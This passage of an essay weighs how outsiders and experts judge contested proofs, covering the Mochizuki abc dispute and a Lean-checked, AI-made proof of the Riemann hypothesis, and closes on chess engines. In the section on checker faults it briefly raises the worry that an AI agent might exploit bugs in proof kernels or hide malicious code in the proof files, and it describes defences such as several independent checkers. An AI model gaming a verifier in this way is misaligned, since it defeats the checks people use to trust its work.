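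If Lean accepts the finished files, abc will be a theorem. That would be little evidence that Mochizuki's proof is correct, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Most number theorists already expected abc to be true, including many who reject his argument.

### Four of Goldman's tests

An outsider can use Goldman's five kinds of evidence to compare the disagreeing experts: their performance in argument, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and their track records.

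Mochizuki's ability to answer objections is almost no evidence for or against his proof. He has answered every objection, usually at much greater length than the objection itself. But he invented the theory and knows it better than anyone else, so he would have answers whether or not the proof worked. His answers would be stronger evidence if they had changed the minds of the people who raised the objections.

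Appraisals of the two sides' expertise do not help an outsider choose between them either. Mochizuki finished his doctorate at Princeton at 23 and proved an important conjecture of Alexander Grothendieck's in the 1990s. Scholze won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2018. Goldman distinguishes between being an expert and having a reputation as one, but nobody seriously doubts that both men are experts. The journal, by contrast, appraised the proof itself. Its acceptance deserves some weight because referees worked on the papers for years. But the decision was made by Mochizuki's colleagues at his own institute, who published the proof despite a public objection that the critics still consider unanswered, so it deserves less weight than acceptance by most journals would.

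Track records favor neither side by much. Mochizuki's earlier successes were in anabelian geometry, the field from which IUT grew, so they are more relevant than success in a distant field would be. But other experts could read and confirm those earlier theorems. Claimed proofs of famous conjectures fail much more often than ordinary papers do, even when the author is excellent. Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a gap that took him and a former student about a year to repair.

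Alpöge's record is a better guide to his new claim, because it includes a recent claim of the same kind. Less than three weeks earlier, he had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, and the teams behind Lean certified it the next day. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who said that there were no proofs yet but that he expected them shortly. Litt's view seems about right. An outsider can think the announcement is very likely true and still wait for the proof files before relying on it.

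The experts' interests are more informative. Mochizuki has spent decades on this work and would lose a great deal by admitting a fatal gap. Scholze and Stix had less at stake, though they would now find it embarrassing to be wrong. Joshi has reason to find a gap that his own theory can fill. Kato may be the most useful witness. He had written a popular book about IUT and is on good terms with Mochizuki, so sceptics would have discounted an endorsement from him. But his project reported that many of its members could not follow the critical step, which is hard to explain by bias.

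### Counting supporters

The remaining evidence is agreement from other experts. In 2018 Ivan Fesenko, one of Mochizuki's most prominent supporters, told *Quanta Magazine* that between 12 and 18 mathematicians had studied the proof in depth and believed it. How strongly their agreement supports the proof depends on what they would have said if it were wrong.

Suppose that a leader has asserted a claim, and that a follower then agrees. The likelihood ratio for the follower's agreement is

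P(follower agrees, if the leader asserts the claim and it is true) / P(follower agrees, if the leader asserts the claim and it is false)

A follower who would agree with whatever the leader said has a probability of 1 of agreeing whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. The table shows how the claim's probability changes if the judge gives it a 20% chance after hearing the leader and five supporters of the same kind then agree. It assumes that the supporters form their opinions independently of one another after hearing the leader.

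| Kind of supporter | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Ratio for each | Probability after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| Checks a little | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 29% |
| Checks carefully | 90% | 30% | 3 | 98% |

Goldman notes that supporters' agreement can be evidence even if they are not completely independent of the leader. They only have to be less likely to agree when the leader is wrong than when the leader is right.

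Several of Mochizuki's supporters work closely with him. Yamashita, who wrote the survey, also works with him on the Lean code. That does not mean Yamashita would believe whatever Mochizuki said, and collaborators are often the first to notice a mistake. Selection is a bigger problem. IUT takes years to learn, and readers who get stuck halfway usually give up. Those who finish are mostly people who found it convincing, so they would largely agree with the proof even if it were wrong.

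The number of sceptics also overstates the evidence against the proof. Most mathematicians who doubt it have not read it, and many of them rely on Scholze and Stix's report, so hundreds of such doubters add little to that report. Conrad's correspondents are much better evidence, because they wrote to him before the report existed. If they had just been tired or impatient, they would probably have given up at different places in 500 pages. They stopped at the same corollary, much as Lewis's independent witnesses told the same story. The most likely explanation is that something is missing there, at least from the text.

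### What the experts should do about each other

Scholze and Mochizuki each know that a brilliant mathematician disagrees with them. Philosophers have asked how much such disagreement should reduce a person's confidence. They mostly discuss *epistemic peers*, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it.

In David Christensen's standard example, from 2007, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks that both should become much less confident, and that neither may dismiss the other's answer without a reason independent of the disputed calculation. Adam Elga defended a precise version of this position in the same year, the *equal-weight view*. On his view, people who find that they disagree should be as confident in their own answer as they would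 have been, before working through the problem, that they would be right if a disagreement arose. For peers, such as the two friends, that probability is 50%.

Thomas Kelly defended a *steadfast view* in 2005. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of rain, and one forecaster correctly says 20% while another misreads it and says 80%. Kelly held that the first forecaster, having assessed the evidence correctly, may be justified in staying at 20%, whereas on the equal-weight view both should move to about 50%. He later softened his position, accepting that a peer's opinion is itself evidence to be weighed with the rest.

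The steadfast view has some appeal in mathematics, where understanding a valid proof is as good a reason for belief as anyone could want. But it is hard to use as advice, because someone who has made a mistake feels just as certain as someone who hasn't, and Scholze and Mochizuki are both certain.

The equal-weight view gives less definite advice here than it seems to, because the two men are probably not peers. Mochizuki knows the theory far better, but Scholze has no attachment to it, and people are bad at finding errors in work they have spent a decade on. Neither reason depends on Corollary 3.12, so Christensen would let each man use the one that favours him. He would not let Mochizuki discount Scholze for misunderstanding the corollary, since that is what they dispute. Yet this alleged misunderstanding is a large part of Mochizuki's case, and his *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding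 Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) devotes a long section to what he regards as mathematical misunderstandings.

Experts may find it hard to judge each other any better than outsiders can. Goldman describes Philip Kitcher's account of "calibration", the way scientists assess each other. A scientist compares a colleague's claims with her own opinions about the subject, or with the opinions of people she has already checked in this way, so either way she starts from her own beliefs. Two camps with opposite opinions about IUT can therefore both calibrate conscientiously and each conclude that the other is unreliable. An outsider has no opinion about the disputed corollary, which may be an advantage here.

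Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people cannot agree to disagree about the probability of an event if they start with the same prior probabilities and update by Bayes' rule. If their current probabilities for the event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that, if there are finitely many possibilities, two people with the same priors who update this way can reach agreement by announcing their probabilities in turn.

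For example, suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 4 at random, and Anna and Ben want to know whether it is 1 or 4. Anna learns only whether it is in the lower half (1 or 2) or the upper half (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is 4. The number is 1.

Anna says 1/2, as she would have for either half. Ben knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, and says 1/3. Anna learns from this that it is not 4. If she had been told "upper half", she would now know that the number was 3 and say 0, but she says 1/2 again. Ben can therefore rule out 3, and he changes his answer to 1/2. Anna never changed her answer, but repeating it after hearing Ben's gave him new information.

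Scholze and Mochizuki talked for a week and still disagreed. Aumann's theorem does not imply that either was irrational in any ordinary sense, because its assumptions are so strong. It requires a common prior, which nobody has shown that real people share. It also assumes ideal Bayesians, who know every logical consequence of what they know. This matters a great deal in mathematics, because ideal Bayesians would see at once whether Corollary 3.12 follows and would have nothing to discuss. The theorem supports a more modest conclusion, that if two people have heard each other out and still disagree, at least one of them probably doubts that the other is reasoning well about the question.

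### Does a novice need expertise to use the tests?

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that Goldman's tests cannot do what Goldman wants, because a novice needs expertise to apply them well in exactly the disputes where she most needs help. Levy accepts that the tests pick out features that go with reliability, and that people use them.

Levy argues that agreement among experts counts only if they are suitably independent, but that scientists depend on each other all the time and are right to. A biologist relies on evolutionary theory without having tested it, and ignores some lines of research because her colleagues have abandoned them. The proper amount of deference varies between fields and even within them. Climate sceptics dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink, and a novice cannot tell whether they have a point without knowing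 how much deference is normal in climate science. Levy compares a novice who tries to work this out for herself to a scientist who speaks confidently outside his own field.

Levy concludes that the tests only extend trust that people already have. Even when people apply them conscientiously, whether they find more reliable sources or more unreliable ones depends on which institutions they trusted to begin with.

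Yamashita's collaboration with Mochizuki is not enough reason for an outsider to discount his support. The repair to Wiles's proof also came from a close collaborator, and nobody holds that against it. An outsider who cannot read either proof needs some other way to tell the two cases apart.

The best reply starts from Levy's concession, in a footnote, that judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one. A judge can build on what the rival experts agree about. Here both camps agree that the public dispute centres on the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, and that most number theorists do not accept the proof. Those facts, together with Kato's and Conrad's reports, are available to people who could not define an elliptic curve. The judge can also watch whether acceptance spreads over time. Experts with no connection to Wiles accepted his proof within a few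 years of its repair, whereas after fourteen years Mochizuki's supporters are still mostly people near him.

Levy could rightly answer that this relies on trusting mathematicians in general. Someone who thought the whole profession was corrupt would not be persuaded by Conrad or by the fate of Wiles's proof. So outsiders cannot use Goldman's tests without some prior trust. But most outsiders do trust mathematicians in general and only lack an opinion about this proof. The tests can still change their minds, and they should conclude that the proof is probably incomplete as written.

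### When able readers cannot follow

Good mathematicians often recognise an important idea before checking the details. A writer in the magazine Inference (2019) notes that number theorists could see that Wiles's first proof was groundbreaking, although it turned out to be flawed. Mathematicians could also see how new Grigori Perelman's ideas were before anyone had verified his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. With IUT, most experts could not find a part they understood and could use elsewhere.

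In 2012 O'Neil concluded that an argument is a proof only if its author can readily convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job. She is right that it is the author's job, since otherwise anyone could take up experts' time by writing 500 obscure pages. But her definition of proof is too strict. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a German schoolteacher, published a solution to a problem that went back to Gauss. Mathematicians found it obscure and thought it had a gap. A few years after Heegner died in 1965, Harold Stark showed that the argument was essentially correct. O'Neil's definition implies that Heegner's unchanged argument became a proof only after his death.

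How much readers' failure to follow a proof counts against it depends partly on why they failed. Suppose an able reader who studies a proof for two years has a 60% chance of following its key step if the proof is correct, and a 5% chance of wrongly thinking she follows it if the proof is wrong. Her failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, which would lower a 50% probability that the proof is correct to 30%. If four readers failed independently, the probability would fall to 3%. But if they all failed because the author left out the same explanation, four failures would be little more informative than one. The members of Project LANA read the same papers and talk to each other, so their failures are not fully independent.

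When readers cannot follow a proof, that is also stronger evidence against the written proof than against the theorem. A written proof should let a competent reader check the conclusion. If many competent readers try for years and cannot, the written proof has a serious defect, even if the author has a correct argument in his head.

Mochizuki explains the failure by saying that the disputed logic is so simple that people refuse to believe it could imply abc, and that they will not study the papers in detail until they are confident that the theory is correct. This could happen to an author with a correct but unfamiliar theory, but an author with a wrong theory could give the same explanation, so it does little to show whether his theory is correct. He hopes that Lean will solve this problem, and it could. If he released a complete formal proof, his critics could no longer say that a step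 was missing. They would have to accept the proof or show that the definitions or the final statement did not mean what he said they did.

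## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis: correct but not understood

Mochizuki has published a long written argument for the abc conjecture but has no complete formal proof. By contrast, in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced a proof of abc, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis with no written argument. Anyone with a large enough computer can check the proof, and Lean experts certified it within about a day, before anyone could explain it.

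### What the hypothesis states

The corrections that Ramanujan left out of his count of primes come from the zeros of the zeta function. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial because they are easy to find and barely affect the count. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every other zero has real part 1/2, which puts them all on one vertical line in the complex plane.

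Ignoring smaller factors, a zero with real part β contributes a correction of about x^β to the count of primes below x. At x = 10²⁰, that is 10¹⁰ if β is 1/2, but 10¹⁵ if β is 3/4. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about Riemann's line, so any zero to the left of it has a partner to the right with a larger correction. The hypothesis therefore means that the count of primes stays as close to its expected value as it can. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, the logarithmic integral misses the number of primes below 100 million by at most about 7,330; the actual error is 754.

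Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed by computer that the first 12 trillion zeros lie on the critical line. But Gauss's guess about the logarithmic integral had also passed every numerical test before Littlewood refuted it, so mathematicians wanted a proof. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and that almost all of them are wrong.

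### Seventeen million lines and a four-page note

On 20 November, Alpöge released a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, as counted in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*. The proof, which he made with Claude, also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

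Alpöge said he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument, and that it would be inappropriate to post an enormous document that nobody could read. He said a written version had run to more than 250,000 pages. A few days later he admitted that this number was a joke and the real length was about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

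Lean can check such a proof because it separates finding a proof from checking it. A person or an AI system may find the proof by any method, including guesswork. Lean turns the result into one very long formal expression, and its kernel checks that every part obeys the rules of logic. This check doesn't depend on Claude's honesty or competence. The proof builds on Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors.

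On 21 November, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof, and wrote that they had "full confidence" in it. They went through four questions from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published on his blog Xena eight days before the release. Buzzard wrote the questions for any Lean proof, but especially for proofs by AI systems.

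### Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean?

Buzzard shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false and nobody could prove it. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove would be worse, because it could turn a famous conjecture into something easy.

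Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line. In words, for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. The formula has n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. It excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there. Lean requires every function to have a value at every input, so Mathlib assigns one by convention.

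A mathematician can compare that line with a textbook in a minute. The definition of ζ takes more care, because the familiar sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … only works when the real part of s is greater than 1. Loeffler and Stoll described Mathlib's definition and the formal hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (July 2025), more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit Claude's argument. They also used the same definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. A serious mistake in the definitions would probably have interfered with that proof, so coherence with known results is good evidence here.

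Other famous theorems and conjectures are much harder to state formally. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is Axiom's proof of it. The proof is good evidence that the statement is true, but the statement could still be weaker than the real theorem.

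### Does the code compile?

A proof compiles when Lean processes every file and finds no errors. AI-made proofs can be so large that compiling them is difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at Claude's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

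Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of its release (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of others reported the same result. Compiling the files took Schiller 52 hours on a smaller machine with 20 cores (*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, 2026).

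Successful compilation is only a first step in checking the proof, although a failure to compile would have been decisive. In Lean, the placeholder "sorry" can stand in for a missing proof, and a file full of these placeholders still compiles, with warnings.

### Does it prove that statement?

A theorem with the right name might depend on a placeholder or an extra assumption, or the code might define "Riemann hypothesis" to mean something else. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and a placeholder would appear in that list. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms, which most of Mathlib also uses. These are the axiom that equivalent statements are equal, an axiom that allows mathematicians to treat related objects as the same, and the axiom of choice.

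To rule out a change of meaning, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independently written tools compared this file with the theorem Alpöge had proved, and both found a match.

One critic, Nielsen, still argued that the proof was empty. He had traced the code back from the main theorem and found a condition meant to express a fact about geometry. The code defines this condition as "True", so everything satisfies it. He concluded that the code certified only that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself.

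Schiller tested this by tracing all 1,478,219 items the theorem depends on. Nielsen was right that the empty condition is there, nine steps down the chain of dependencies. But Schiller found that the proof passes the condition along with no sign that it uses any information from it. He compares this to a proof that 5 = 2 + 3 that also carries a record stating that true is true. The record is useless, but the sum is still correct. If the kernel is sound and the final statement is the right one, an empty step in the middle can't make the theorem false.

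Schiller says that his audit does not certify the proof. He did not trace the other constructions that Nielsen criticised, but his logical point applies to them too. Nielsen's objection would be serious against a written proof, where a reader relies on each step meaning what it appears to mean. A kernel checks only whether each step follows, whatever the names used. Nielsen's mistake still shows how hard the code is to read, since a name like "geometry" can suggest an idea that the argument does not use.

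### Does it exploit a fault in the checker?

A faulty kernel might accept a false proof. This worry grew in 2026, when AI models became good at finding bugs and people discovered several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

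The usual defence is to run several checkers that different people have written, in the hope that they do not share a bug. On the day of the release, Sutherland reported these results:

| Checker | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | Lean's own kernel, run again on every file | accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | an independent kernel in the language Rust | accepted the full proof in 28 minutes |
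| lean4lean | an independent kernel | accepted all files, five of them after he raised a limit on computing steps |
| con-leche | a checker with its own proof of correctness | accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds |

Older versions of con-leche had given no verdict because they could not handle one kind of definition in the proof. Sutherland recorded this too and explained that it was not a rejection.

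Several kernels can still share a fault if they all follow the same flawed rules. Con-leche addresses this problem with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. A bug in nanoda or a gap in Lean's logic could explain a false proof passing nanoda, but neither would explain its passing con-leche. Breitner, who works on Lean, created con-leche during a leave that began in July 2026, when the kernel bugs were widely discussed.

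The checkers also worked on an exported file containing only the finished proof, so any malicious code Claude might have hidden in the source files could not have reached them.

### What still rests on human reading

Using more checkers does not help with Buzzard's first question, whether the formal statement is what mathematicians mean. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is not, and a 1 in 100 chance that any given checker would accept a false proof. If the checkers fail independently, using three reduces the second risk to one in a million. The total risk remains about 1 in 1,000, because all the checkers start from the same statement. To reduce it further, people have to read the statement and the definitions behind it. This is much less work than reading the proof, and number theorists had done it before the proof existed.

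The checks still require some trust in machines and the people who run them. Sutherland ran his with Claude Code, a programming agent made by the company whose model wrote the proof. So did Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who describes his checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If theirs had been the only checks, the verification would not have been independent. But the proof-checking programs are ordinary software that runs without Claude, Sutherland published the commands, and anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks.

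Most people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis have not checked the proof by running Lean themselves and are relying on testimony, as they would for any other theorem. They are still in a much better position than an outsider judging Mochizuki's proof. The Lean community has an interest in Lean's reputation, but certifying a false proof of such a famous conjecture would have ruined that reputation, and any sceptic could have exposed the mistake. An outsider can rely on the fact that many people could have reported a failed check and nobody did, without having to decide which experts are more brilliant or less biased.

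### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI had published a very large collection of AI-made mathematics in October. Reports of its size differ. Buzzard, on Xena, counts 722 papers, while *Quanta Magazine* counted 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The likeliest explanation is that some results take up more than one paper. Buzzard also gives two figures for Lean code, which would fit together for the same reason:

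| OpenAI's October release | Count |
|---|---|
| Papers | 722 |
| Papers with some Lean code | about 325 (45%) |
| Theorems with Lean code | 290 |
| Of those, theorems whose code does not state the paper's main theorem | about 38 |

"Comes with Lean code" is therefore a much weaker claim than "Lean has checked the main theorem". One paper by OpenAI's model contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, and Buzzard has the impression that it published before some of the formal proofs were complete. He also had no reason to think that the remaining code would fail his tests, which people had not run systematically.

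Three of the papers have been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. They are less than 1% of the roughly 400 papers without code, but that figure includes only errors found in the first few weeks.

Even when Lean has checked the main theorem, the written proof can be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example with the polynomial

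p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

An incorrect proof that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1 factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This gives −1 at x = 0, where p is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When ChatGPT was asked to put the argument into Lean, it returned a correct proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have thought that it had confirmed the original argument.

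Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which OpenAI announced in September. OpenAI's model had proved that, with a suitable external force, a smooth flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written proof controls m derivatives of a solution by using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorems need m + 5 because they are proved differently. A second estimate, about pressure, differs in both its content and its proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not say that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the code does not verify the written proof.

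They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can solve even that. But the result is about every possible text, and we can infer little from it about how hard it is to compare one lemma with its translation. When they asked ChatGPT to look, it found the mismatch between m + 4 and m + 5 in under four minutes.

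### Finding gaps in human proofs

The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had been working on his own proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, without AI. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Masullo's 940-page draft, a year earlier than planned. Brian Conrad, the number theorist whose correspondents had got stuck on Mochizuki's corollary, had been reading it for months. According to Torres, about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found with the help of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready.

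AI models sometimes report errors that aren't there, so a report of an error is not proof of one. But an expert can usually assess a specific objection to one step much more easily than a 940-page proof, so an unreliable critic can still be very useful, more so than an unreliable author, whose every step the reader has to check. If the models had found nothing wrong, that would have been some evidence for Masullo's proof, though far weaker than a kernel's acceptance.

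Hiroki Fukui, the forensic psychiatrist who wrote *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, found a gap in his own proof by formalising it in Lean. He had sent a journal a long proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer said that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a hidden error, declined to look for it, and advised him to formalise the argument. Fukui had never written Lean, so AI agents did most of the typing. The last step forced him to state separately a claim he had passed over in the manuscript, and he saw that he had no proof of it.

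The reviewer's judgment was reasonable. The manuscript was long and initially seemed very unlikely to be correct, so an expert's time was better spent elsewhere. With Lean, Fukui could test his work without relying on his reputation or anyone's patience, and the test would have worked equally well if he had been right.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

Philosophers had argued about such proofs since the four colour theorem was proved. Tymoczko argued in 1979 that its proof let an empirical element into mathematics. His argument rested on the view that a proof should be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through the whole of it and see that it works. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable is not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, an unsurveyable proof can be perfectly good, and people only need another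 way to check it.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of the four colour theorem that a general-purpose kernel could check, so mathematicians no longer had to trust a program built for that one problem. Hales began to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2003, while his referees were still struggling to check it, and finished in 2014. He estimates that the formal proof, about 500,000 lines long, took about 20 person-years of work. Claude produced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

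Tymoczko is still right that relying on a kernel means relying on a fact about what some computers did. But mathematicians also rely on facts about what other people did. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and no referee ever read it all. Mathematicians announced that it was complete in 1983 but closed the last major gap only in 2004, with a further 1,200 pages. It is hard to see why trusting a hundred authors to have read carefully is more respectable than trusting a kernel.

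The stronger complaint is that people learn little from a proof that no one can follow in full. Cryptographers have even designed proofs that convince the checker that a statement is true but reveal nothing else, including why it is true.

### What understanding would add

Three months before the release, Terence Tao warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that a major result might soon have a verified proof that no human understood well enough to explain. He argued that solving problems has always served several goals at once, so nobody had to say which mattered. A person who solved a hard problem usually also developed a technique, taught it to students and explained it to colleagues. AI systems can now produce the solution without the technique, the teaching or the explanation.

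Tao divides work on a theorem into five stages. The first three are finding a proof, verifying it and explaining it clearly. In the fourth, which he calls digestion, other mathematicians absorb it into their own work. In the last and slowest stage, the result enters the textbooks in its most natural form, often with a better proof than the first one. If AI speeds up the early stages much more than the later ones, he expects "proof indigestion", in which verified proofs pile up faster than people can learn from them.

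On 20 November 2026, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well digested they were (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A readable proof that an idealised fluid without friction can break down in finite time came first. A similar result for fluids with friction came second, because its paper showed the general strategy but still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last.

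Mathematicians can use the theorem immediately, without understanding the proof. Many results in number theory assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller showed that a fast primality test is always correct if that hypothesis holds, and we now know that it does. Mathematicians who use the theorem this way are like Grundmann's Max, who relied on a brilliant friend, except that they also have a certificate.

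Mathematicians cannot yet do much with the method. Someone who understood why the proof works could say which other problems the method might solve, where it would fail and which parts are unnecessary. The proof might contain ideas worth more than the theorem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes similar views among other leading mathematicians. Maryna Viazovska, for instance, thinks the value of mathematics lies in asking meaningful questions and understanding the answers.

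Understanding the proof would add little to the theorem's credibility, which is already about as high as that of any long proof. It would mostly guard against a mistake in the formal statement, since someone who understood the argument would notice if it proved something other than the Riemann hypothesis.

Digestion has started, and it is uneven. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the argument into three steps:

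1. A certain sum over the primes stays below a limit of about √x, throughout stretches that begin arbitrarily far along the number line.
2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would eventually push the sum over that limit, so there is no such zero.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left of it either.

Anyone who knows that zeros produce corrections to the count of primes can follow the second and third steps in outline. Almost all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetric function into another, and much other modern number theory. A judge can therefore understand how the proof fits together while having no idea why its hardest part is true.

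The code has also become much shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five theorems. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it the next day. Most of the original 17 million lines were therefore unnecessary, as Alpöge had suspected. At 40 lines to a page, the short version would still fill about 1,900 pages, and shorter formal proofs aren't always clearer. Sernau's team also released a 300,000-line edition intended to be more readable.

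Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide in the style of classical number theory, covering only the original hypothesis. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions, none of which it fully proves. Readers who want to know why those assumptions are true still have to read the Lean code. The proof has attracted a lot of interest, and on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

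AI systems can also help with this work. Rubinstein, for example, wrote his guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini. Tao sees a danger in polished AI exposition. Human authors tend to leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show readers where to slow down. A text that makes every step look equally easy can be hard to learn from, even if it is pleasant to read. Rubinstein's guide could also contain mistakes, because the kernels checked only the code. A mistake in the guide would be a reason to doubt its explanation, but not the theorem.

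## Chess engines: following a superior player and learning from it

A chess engine normally recommends a move without proving that it is best, whereas a formal proof shows every step. The engine searches millions of possible continuations, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and picks the move that leads to the best estimated position. Strong players prepare for games with engines and accept many moves they could not justify themselves.

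### Results that anyone can read

Players trust engines mainly because chess games end in a win, a loss or a draw, and anyone who knows the rules can see which. They can therefore see that a program keeps winning without understanding its moves. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a match in 1997, and engines have become much stronger since.

Players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

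1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Magnus Carlsen led the human rankings in December 2026 with a rating of 2804, 12 points ahead of both Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura (ChessBase, *FIDE ratings*, 2026). The engine Stockfish 18 had a rating of 3612 on a single processor in February (Schüle, *CEGT*, 2026). If the two scales matched, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in 100 games against the engine.

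Engine and human ratings are not really on the same scale, because a rating only compares players within one pool and engine ratings come from games between engines. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3829 in one variant of chess and 4093 in another. But nobody in the field doubts that engines are far stronger than people.

These results are direct evidence about the engine but only indirect evidence about any one of its moves. If a grandmaster doubts a move, plays the other side of the position against the engine and loses, she learns little about the move, because she would probably have lost from either side. A fairer test would have the engine play both sides in many games, half starting with its move and half with the one she prefers. That test would still miss anything the engine systematically misjudges.

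She can also suggest replies and see how the engine answers them. Each line ends in a position she can assess herself, so she can check any line she thinks of, though not every possible line. She may still not see what the lines have in common.

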